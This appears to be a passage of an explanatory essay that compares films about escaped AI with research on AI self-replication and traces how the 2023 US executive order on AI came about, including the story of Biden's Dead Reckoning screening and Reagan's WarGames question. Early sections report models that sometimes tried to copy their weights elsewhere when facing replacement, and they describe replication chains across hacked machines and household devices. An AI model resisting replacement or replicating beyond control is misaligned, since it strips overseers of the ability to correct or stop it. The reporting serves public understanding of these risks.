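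*Her* comes closest to how companies run AI, with a separate operating system for each customer and one of them holding thousands of conversations at once. Its systems then coordinate and leave together. Anthropic looked for such coordination in its incidents and found none, because every run involved a single copy of Claude working alone. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, but each did so independently. The films don't consider this kind of danger, in which many copies make the same mistake without communicating.

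### How well AI systems can copy themselves

AI models' measured ability to self-replicate has risen quickly. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families covering the separate skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running. They judged that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat. The models succeeded at many of the component tasks, but the researchers did not have them combine the steps into a full replication.

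In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) reported tests in which each model was told to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working AI system there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of runs, and GPT-5, from August 2025, never succeeded.

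The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. This is a good measure of the skills involved in self-replication, but the models weren't copying themselves. The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15 per cent of all its runs. Each target had a single easy flaw and no defences.

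Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, copied itself, weights included, in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and the researchers then ended the chain. The chain meets even the strict definition of self-replication, although people had chosen the machines, made them vulnerable and told the model what to do.

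As for whether a model would do this without being told, Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. This is the nearest real parallel to Ava, who escapes when Nathan is about to erase her, though she leaves in her only body rather than copying herself.

The newest measurements come from Anthropic. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) examined whether a small model could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion parameters (another word for weights) completed one step of replication, getting an AI model running, on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the other steps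 but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and stronger ones could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records critics' objections that the experiments were too simple, that the model in control ran on a different machine, and that none of this amounted to self-replication. Zhou and Freeman largely concede the first objection. The second is more serious for the experiments on household devices, since a program that depends on a computer elsewhere can be stopped by switching that computer off. It doesn't apply to the Qwen chain, in which each copy ran on the machine it had taken over.

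*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. The researchers reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they had on it disagreed. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they had no obvious reason to play the danger down. But their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the sharp rise that Air and colleagues measured. Their warning that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world still holds. They add that nobody could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

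AI companies' own rules now give self-replication less weight, even though measured ability has risen. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 mentioned it as a risk, but Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has since dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its next level of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer holds up a release because of it.

### The computers an escaped AI would need

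An AI that leaves its makers' computers has to run on someone else's. *Transcendence* is the only one of the four films that takes this seriously. The upload needs money, a desert site and two years of construction, and its enemies can attack the site with artillery because they know where it is. Samantha moves "past matter", Ava carries everything she needs in her head, and the Entity seems to run on the internet as a whole, although the internet is made up of computers that each belong to someone.

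The hardware a real AI system needs depends on the size of the model. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a larger Qwen model needed two. The strongest commercial models need much more, and an owner would probably notice if a stranger's AI took over that much expensive equipment. Zhou and Freeman argue that such processors aren't strictly necessary, and in one experiment they ran a small model across 15 cheap television boxes. This approach is slower, and they expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, it would spread from one device to about a thousand in a month.

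An escaped AI in the near future might be very capable or very hard to find, but would struggle to be both. The Entity is both, so it is a poor guide to defence. Checks on who rents computing power could catch a large model that tries to rent servers to run on. They would not stop a small model from spreading through television boxes. The remedy there is for manufacturers to sell more secure devices and keep updating them.

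## The Camp David screening of Dead Reckoning and how the story grew

Early on 30 October 2023, before President Biden signed the 2023 order, the Associated Press (AP) published an article about how he had arrived at it. The story that Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David comes from two short paragraphs of that article, and later reports of the screening seem to be based on them.

Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, wrote that AI was "seemingly inescapable" for Biden, and that he relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Dead Reckoning*. They described the Entity in a sentence and then quoted Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden wasn't already worried before the film about how AI could go wrong, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

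### What Reed's remark means

Reed more or less took it for granted that Biden was already concerned about AI, and he added the film as another source of worry. His sentence has the form of a conditional, but people don't normally use this form to lay down a condition. A plumber might tell a homeowner, "If you weren't already worried about the pipes, there's plenty more to worry about in the attic." The plumber assumes that the pipes are a worry and is adding the attic to the list. Reed's word "more" makes little sense unless he also assumed an existing worry.

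Biden was already holding meetings about AI in June, before the film opened, which suggests he was concerned beforehand, although the word "if," read strictly, leaves that open.

Reed didn't mention the order in this remark. He also didn't quote anything Biden said during or after the film, or say which parts worried Biden. It might have been the sinking of the submarine, which Boak and O'Brien picked out, or the scene in Venice where the Entity imitates a colleague's voice. The voice imitation would have been familiar to Biden, since he had heard cloned voices in real demonstrations.

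Reed was in the room, so he is a good witness to the screening, but he never claimed that the film changed a decision. He may also have been half joking. The article came out on the morning of the signing, when White House staff had good reason to give reporters an entertaining anecdote.

### What else the AP article credits

The film takes up very little of the article. Boak and O'Brien described months of meetings before the order was drafted. Biden's council of science advisers spent two meetings mainly on AI, and the subject came up at two Cabinet meetings as well. Biden questioned technology executives and civil society groups about what AI could do. In June, he told a group of advocates in a San Francisco hotel ballroom to take as long as they needed.

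Biden also saw fake AI images of himself and of his dog, and some bad AI poetry. Reed told the AP that voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation, was "incredible and terrifying". Biden worried that scammers would call older people in a relative's voice.

Regret over social media also played a part. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with its risks, and that young Americans now had mental health problems as a result. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled him saying they couldn't move "at a normal government pace" on AI. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition.

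Biden heard about AI's promise as well as its dangers. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed how it could model extreme floods.

Elsewhere in the article, Boak and O'Brien wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds "led the president to prioritize" labels and watermarks for AI output. They made no such causal claim about the film, which Biden watched to relax. The AP updated the article after the signing, but the passage about the film is the same in the later version carried by SHOOTonline, a trade publication.

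### How other outlets retold it

The strongest version of the story appeared on the evening of 31 October, about 38 hours after the first. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* (2023) said Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" after seeing the film. It then quoted Reed's remark, which doesn't support that claim.

Fortune had carried the AP article on its website. Two days later it published a second piece, by Hagy and Jones (2023), *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*. They wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Further down, they noted that nobody knew when he had watched the film and that the order had taken months to prepare. Readers who got that far had good reason to doubt the headline.

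Keller (2023) wrote in the Military.com article *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* on 2 November that the film had "in part inspired" Biden's latest push on AI. He attributed this to a White House official, meaning Reed. He also wrote that the screening "particularly alarmed" the president, although Reed had not said that the film alarmed Biden more than the faked images or voices did.

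By 11 November the attribution had changed as well. Modern Diplomacy's *White House says ‘Mission: Impossible’ increased Joe Biden’s concerns about AI* (2023) presents one aide's remark as the position of the White House.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Wording | What the film is said to have affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Boak and O'Brien, quoting Reed | Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" | His worries |
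| 31 October | ComicBook.com | Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" | His decision |
| 1 November | Hagy and Jones | The Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" | His decision, in part |
| 2 November | Keller | His push on AI was "in part inspired by" the screening | His decision, in part |
| 11 November | Modern Diplomacy | His concerns "intensified after watching" | His worries |

The story therefore grew in a sudden jump rather than steadily from one outlet to the next. Almost at once, writers replaced a claim about Biden's worries with one about his decision. Some later versions were milder.

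The headlines often claimed more than the articles. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, puts the film before Biden's serious interest in AI, which reverses Reed's order of events. But the article itself mentions the earlier meetings and says only that the film seems to have contributed. It also points out that Biden had heard real voice cloning of the kind used to impersonate Benji in the film.

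Blaze News' *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* went furthest in adding testimony, reporting that Biden himself "said that it further inspired him" to issue the order. It cited his chief of staff, but Reed quoted no such statement. Blaze News and The A.V. Club also both misidentified Reed as chief of staff, a job Zients held.

Some writers were more careful. Kilander (2023) wrote in the Independent article *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night* that Hollywood had added to concerns Biden was already discussing in official meetings. That is a fair reading of Reed's remark that Biden found plenty more to worry about, which presumably means his concern grew. Popverse, an entertainment site, said only that the film "might have had a slight influence" on Biden's decision-making.

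Even the cautious versions add a small detail. Both Popverse and Hagy and Jones have Reed saying that AI "impressed and alarmed" Biden before he watched the film, but the AP article doesn't date Reed's comment. The writers inferred the order of events, which is probably right.

### When Biden saw the film

The AP's "one weekend" is still the best available date for the screening. Sixteen weekends fell between the American release of *Dead Reckoning* on Wednesday 12 July and the AP article on Monday 30 October. Modern Diplomacy put the screening after the July release, which is likely but isn't in the AP article. Presidents can sometimes see films early. According to the Reagan Library's list of films he watched in office, Ronald Reagan saw the James Bond film *Octopussy* on 21 May 1983, about three weeks before it opened in America.

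The date of the screening determines whether the film could have influenced the order. If Biden watched it on the first weekend after it opened, he saw it before the companies made their voluntary commitments on 21 July and had more than three months left to ask for changes to the order. If he watched it on the last weekend of October, it came too late, because he had already met his aides on Thursday 26 October to review and finalise the text. A record of his weekends at Camp David would rule out some dates, but one of Reed's emails or a projectionist's log would be better evidence.

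No public account by Biden of the screening has come to light. At the signing, he talked about watching a fake video of himself, and Kilander quotes him as saying he had asked, "When the hell did I say that?" He then explained how fraudsters could use a three-second recording to fool a person's family. The film would have been an obvious example, since a villain does this to Tom Cruise's character, but the remarks Kilander quotes don't mention it.

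Other accounts trace the order to earlier events. In March 2023, four months before the film's release, Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar demonstrated AI to him on a laptop in the Oval Office. In the WIRED profile *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, Levy (2024) wrote that everything followed from the shock of ChatGPT.

Aides to Biden and Barack Obama told NBC News that Obama had also influenced the administration's AI policy. According to Blaze News's summary of the report, Biden and Obama discussed AI by telephone in June 2023, and Biden then asked Obama to talk to his team about policy. Obama stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, offered suggestions for the order, and helped prepare for the voluntary commitments. The film makes a more interesting headline, but Obama's suggestions are a much likelier source of the order's actual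 provisions.

### Later uses of the story

The film-makers don't appear to have responded publicly to the report, which is a little surprising because it was excellent publicity for a series with another film on the way. But McQuarrie had described *Dead Reckoning* as reassurance for anxious audiences, so it would have been awkward if the film had left the president more worried.

Politicians seem to have made little use of the story or the Entity's name either. Those who cited films in debates about AI mostly chose older ones. The columnist Taylor Millard did joke about the 2023 order, opening an opinion piece late that year by suggesting that it might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". He added that the film had reportedly left Biden shaken, which was another addition to what Reed said. The joke could have made the order look frivolous, but there is little sign that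 it influenced President Trump's decision to revoke the order in January 2025.

Journalists have kept referring to the Entity for longer. Looper wrote that the film had "terrified" Biden, and Military.com was still asking in 2026 whether armed forces were building the Entity. These articles use the name as shorthand, like "Skynet", although "the Entity" is far less common and needs more explanation.

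### Reagan's question about WarGames

Keller was right that another president had watched a worrying film about computers at Camp David. The film was *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983. In it, a teenager dials into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and thinks he has found a new game. The computer can't tell the game from reality and nearly starts a nuclear war.

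Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood because they came to his parents' dinner parties. He told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he rang her office and arranged for the film to go to Camp David. According to the Reagan Library's list, the president watched it there on Saturday 4 June.

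According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan met senior Cabinet members, his national security staff and sixteen members of Congress on Wednesday 8 June to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. During the meeting he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length, while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and America's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

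Vessey promised to find out. A week later he returned and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think."

He could answer quickly because others had been thinking about the problem for years. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who dealt with communications and intelligence. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and knew how easily both superpowers were getting into each other's systems. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to memos, working groups and studies, and fifteen months later to a presidential directive, NSDD-145.

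Kaplan also traces the film's idea to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California. Ware had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. The man in charge of designing the Pentagon's first network found the paper annoying and asked not to have to deal with security yet. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer Walter Parkes asked Ware whether an outsider could dial into NORAD's computer. Ware, who had helped design its software, told them that officers sometimes left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

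The Pentagon had ignored Ware's warning the first time, but it heard the warning again from the president, who had got it from a Hollywood film. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that making a film was "a more potent way of escalating the issue". The historian David Kirby calls this "the WarGames effect" and has found other scientists who advised film-makers partly because they hoped to frighten the public into paying attention.

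### What the directive did

Reagan signed NSDD-145, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It covers systems that handle classified or other sensitive government information, and warns that they are open to "unauthorized electronic access". It created a steering group of senior officials and a committee headed by whoever held Latham's post, and it made the director of the NSA responsible for approving security standards and equipment.

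The directive only partly matches the film. It was to focus first on computers connected to telecommunications systems, and Broderick's character gets in through such a connection. But the intruders it lists are foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals, while the film's intruder is a bored teenager. It also doesn't cover keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, which is the film's main argument. Lasker recalled that the real commander of NORAD had liked that message when they met during the research.

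Kaplan writes that NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing all computer servers and networks in the United States. The directive itself gave the government a smaller role with private companies, which it was to encourage, advise and "where appropriate" assist. The NSA's powers were still broad enough to alarm Congress, because the agency wasn't supposed to spy on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, wrote a bill to take those powers away, and Congress passed it. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990 (National Security Council letter, 1992).

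*WarGames* also influenced legislation more publicly. In 1984, while Congress was considering the first federal bills against hacking, members watched clips of the film at committee hearings. Bankston said that people at the time described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those bills led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law on hacking. Because the film was used as evidence in an open debate, the link doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a private conversation.

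### What the WarGames story leaves uncertain

The link between Reagan's question and the directive is the weakest. Kaplan has done far more research on it than anyone has on Biden's screening. The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) quotes his New York Times article on the subject, in which he said he drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. But declassified papers from 1983 describe the directive's origins quite differently.

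The papers include an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a covering note written by a CIA official on 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a directive President Carter had issued in November 1977. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*, Reagan's question, Vessey or Latham.

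The note could support either side. Carter's directive was nearly six years old, and officials might have revised it anyway. The Reagan White House had also recently issued another directive on telecommunications, and the CIA official complained that agencies had not had enough say in it. But the group met less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. The note also calls it especially significant that the new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, a change one would expect if the president had just asked about a boy using a modem.

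It is also unclear how much of the directive Latham wrote. Kaplan says he drafted it and put the NSA in charge, but the NSA's September 1983 draft already gave the agency's director most of the responsibility. That draft let the steering group choose the new committee's chairman. A later, undated draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, gave the chair to a representative of the secretary of defence, and the final text gave it to the holder of Latham's job. These changes suggest that his influence grew during the drafting, though he may well have been working through the NSA from the start.

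Congress was independently moving in the same direction. In June 1985 an official from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending and programmes, testified about NSDD-145. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) describes the directive as broadly in line with a House subcommittee's recommendations in a report on computer security and privacy. Because two groups reached similar conclusions, it is harder to believe that there would have been no policy without a film.

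Not everyone who was at the screening remembers it as a lesson about computer security. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, told MEL Magazine that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" Reagan's doctor replied first, saying that he had done it himself, by which he meant getting a payphone to work with the ring from a drinks can, as Broderick does in the film. In Kaplan's account, the president asked Vessey almost the same question as his wife four days later. He may have repeated hers, or the two memories may have merged over the years.

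Weinberg thought the film was about nuclear accidents and that it strengthened Reagan's existing wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. But he rejected the idea that films influenced Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He said Reagan watched films for enjoyment and had formed his views long before. People who worked for a president have a reason to say this, because it makes the president look more serious. Biden's staff, however, were apparently happy in 2023 to have his viewing of Dead Reckoning mentioned.

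Retellings have also distorted this story. SlashFilm's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* moves the screening to the White House and merges the question with the directive, as if Reagan had watched the film and then signed it. MEL Magazine's article wrongly says that privacy concerns prevented the new committee from forming. The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee issued its own governing procedures, and the steering group above it published the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) two years after the directive.

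### The two screenings compared

For all these doubts, far more of the chain is visible in Reagan's case.

| Link in the chain | Reagan and *WarGames* | Biden and *Dead Reckoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the screening | 4 June 1983, in an official list | "One weekend" in 2023 |
| How the film got there | A screenwriter called Nancy Reagan's office | Unknown |
| What the president did next | Four days later, asked his top general whether it could happen | Unknown |
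| Who followed it up | Vessey and Latham, within about a week | Nobody known |
| Policy work afterwards | A group met from 29 August 1983 to revise an older directive | Work on the order continued, but no known change followed the film |
| Main gap | Whether the question caused the revision | Everything after the screening |

The most important difference is that Reagan put a question to Vessey in front of witnesses, which turned a private reaction into a task for the Pentagon. If Biden had asked an adviser to find out whether an AI could really hide in the world's computer networks, somebody would have had to write an answer, and historians could one day look for it. Reed's remark doesn't establish whether Biden asked, but papers from his presidency may eventually settle the matter.

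Computer security was a new subject for an American president in June 1983, so a film could plausibly have brought it to his attention. Biden had already been dealing with AI for months when *Dead Reckoning* opened.

Stories like these are also highly selective. The Reagan Library's list has well over 300 entries, and hardly any of those films is credited with influencing policy. On 7 June 1986, Reagan watched *Short Circuit*, a comedy in which a military robot comes to life and escapes from its makers. It is much closer to an escaped-AI film than *WarGames*, but nobody seems to have credited it with prompting a directive.

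## What the 2023 order says and where its provisions came from

If Biden's film night changed the 2023 order, the change should appear in the text. The order is public, as are several documents that companies, researchers and the White House wrote earlier in 2023, so anyone can check which ideas were written down before *Dead Reckoning* opened.

### How the order divides

Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out eight principles near the start. Under these principles, AI should be safe and secure, and the government should encourage innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI carefully, and lead other countries towards common safeguards.

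Most of the rest is a list of jobs for officials. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's description of the order as a "111-page laundry list of priorities". *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements, assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. About two thirds were in the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The largest topic was hiring AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements. Safety testing, the protection of infrastructure and networks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 23 combined.

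The safety section also covers labels for AI-generated pictures and sound, and checks on companies that make custom DNA. On civil rights, the attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons, while other officials wrote guidance on hiring, housing and welfare benefits. The Labor Department had to draw up principles for employers on job losses, surveillance and pay. The privacy section is short, and much of it concerns the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. Under guidance from the budget office, each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and adopt minimum safeguards wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. The order also covers visas at length, a subject unrelated to the film.

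Counts like these don't measure importance, as Stanford HAI acknowledged. Only a few of the 150 requirements concern the reports that AI companies had to give the government, but the companies probably cared about those requirements most.

### The passages closest to the film

Two passages in the order could have come out of a conversation about the Entity. The first defines a "dual-use foundation model", the order's name for the most powerful and potentially dangerous models. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

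The order gives three examples of these tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to attack a wide range of targets, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The Entity does the last two for most of the film. But one example is enough to meet the definition, so a model could fall under it solely because it could help non-experts develop biological weapons.

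In the second passage, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both. They also had to report how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on four dangers, the last of which was "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

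The word "any" makes this requirement weaker than it looks, because a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no results to send.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to be reported. Until it did, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the 10²⁶ training threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about a month.

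Neither passage would have applied to the Entity, an American government weapon, because the duty to report on models fell on companies. Biden asked his advisers to prepare a separate memorandum on AI in military and intelligence systems within 270 days. The order doesn't require a licence to train a powerful model or a kill switch of the kind Stuart Russell had asked senators for in July, and it has no plan for dealing with an AI already loose in the world's networks. The words "rogue" and "sentient" do not appear in it, and the two phrases closest to the film total twenty words.

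Another provision might have unintentionally hindered an escaped AI. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Biden based this provision on a national emergency over hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. An AI trying to rent servers through a foreign reseller would have faced the same identity check as any other customer.

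### The voluntary commitments

The four dangers in the reporting duty had come up before. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would test new models before release, share information about risks, guard unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and pictures, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covered much the same issues.

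The promise about testing came with a list of five dangers. Four of them reappear in the order, in the same sequence.

| Voluntary commitments, 21 July 2023 | The 2023 order, 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities | Discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits |
| Tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
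| Models that can copy themselves or "self-replicate" | "Self-replication or propagation" |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not in this list, but covered at length elsewhere |

That is unlikely to be a coincidence. The order probably drew on the July list, or both texts had a common source. The line about self-replication also appears unchanged in a September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

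The self-replication provision in the commitments is very unlikely to have come from the film. Only one weekend fell between the American release and the commitments, so if Biden saw the film then, his staff had five days to add the provision and get seven rival companies to accept it. The White House fact sheet published with the commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also lists twenty other governments that officials had already consulted. But a private screening in June would have left more time, so older documents are better evidence.

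### What was on paper before the film opened

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities, including deception and "self-proliferation". A self-proliferating model might break out of its local environment, perhaps by getting an engineer to help, then earn money, rent computers in the cloud and run many other AI systems on them. This sounds more like *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence* than *Dead Reckoning*. The researchers revised the paper in September, so some details of the list may date from after May. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help explain why those companies' July promises included a similar item.

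The closest match to the order's definition is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which gives four examples of capabilities dangerous enough to justify regulation. The last is "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order includes three of the four, in the same sequence, and leaves out personalised disinformation. The paper also suggests using a very large amount of computing power as a first way to identify the models that matter.

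Anderljung and colleagues revised the paper in November, after Biden had signed the order, so they could conceivably have added the matching phrase then. But their abstract was circulating by 11 July, the day before the film opened, and it already proposed requiring developers to register with regulators and report to them.

Biden's meetings about AI also began well before July. Levy dates the Oval Office demonstration to March. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) describes a lesson in April that included ChatGPT and faked videos of Biden. The two accounts may refer to the same session. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, describes him hosting Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues in the White House that spring. Reed was beginning to think people were not frightened enough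 of AI. Reed, who later watched the film with Biden, was therefore worried months before the film came out, and he was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy.

The table adds the official meetings from the White House fact sheet.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March or April | Biden sees a demonstration of ChatGPT |
| Spring | Reed meets Tristan Harris and his colleagues |
| May | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; the White House science office asks for outside advice on AI |
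| June | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco, and discusses AI with Obama |
| July | Kamala Harris meets consumer, labour and civil rights leaders |
| 12 July | *Dead Reckoning* opens in the United States |
| 21 July | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments; the White House announces that it is developing an executive order |
| August | Biden's science adviser says new safeguards will come fast |
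| 26 October | Biden and his aides review and finalise the order |
| 30 October | Biden signs it |

The July commitments lack some of the order's contents, such as the legal force of the Defense Production Act, the numerical thresholds and the rules for cloud companies. These could have entered the drafts after Biden saw the film, and it is impossible to tell when they did without the drafts. But the published proposals already included compulsory reporting, and nothing in the film resembles a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

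### Who supplied the provisions

Several groups have a much better documented claim to have shaped the order than the film-makers do. The companies had negotiated the July promises, and the order turned some of these into duties, such as describing how they protected their models' weights. Outside researchers answered the science office's call for advice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with which Anderljung was also affiliated, posted its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* on 20 July 2023. Its recommendations for the most advanced models ranged from safety research to risk assessments around their release.

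RAND, the think tank whose Willis Ware had advised the writers of *WarGames*, was more directly involved. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises an investigation by Politico. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited the same investigation in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate on 19 September 2023. According to Cruz, however, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

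In his hostile letter, Cruz treats the order as a plan to control speech. But the two sides disagree only about how much RAND wrote. Matheny himself had said days before the signing that RAND had helped.

Critics have also asked whose interests such experts served. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic, to help with AI policy. Buchanan's research centre got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Nobody in this dispute has suggested that section 4 came from a film.

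Much of the material on civil rights and government use came from the administration's own earlier work. The order's minimum safeguards for agencies draw on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022 and NIST's framework of January 2023, both of which it names. Campaigners also pressed the administration, and ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union told Boak and O'Brien that her organisation had met the White House to try to make sure that AI tools "work for all of us and not just a few". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped to write earlier principles, said that police and border agencies' use of AI was one of the hardest problems inside the government. The order mostly put off dealing with policing by asking the attorney general for a report within a year. According to Political Wire, Politico thought that the order's length was partly an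 attempt to cover up disagreements between rival camps on AI.

Obama's role is harder to determine. After their telephone call in June, he and Biden discussed AI again over lunch at the White House, according to NBC News. Landers and Barr add that Obama met AI company leaders, academics and campaigners, and discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He raised national security and bias with the companies. Zients called his advice "critical". All of this comes from people with reason to flatter a former president, and none of them identified a provision he suggested. But his involvement began before the film opened and lasted for months.

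### Whether the film added urgency

The film could still have made Biden hurry without adding anything to the order's text. Reed's remark about Biden finding plenty more to worry about fits that possibility better than it fits the claim that the film inspired the order.

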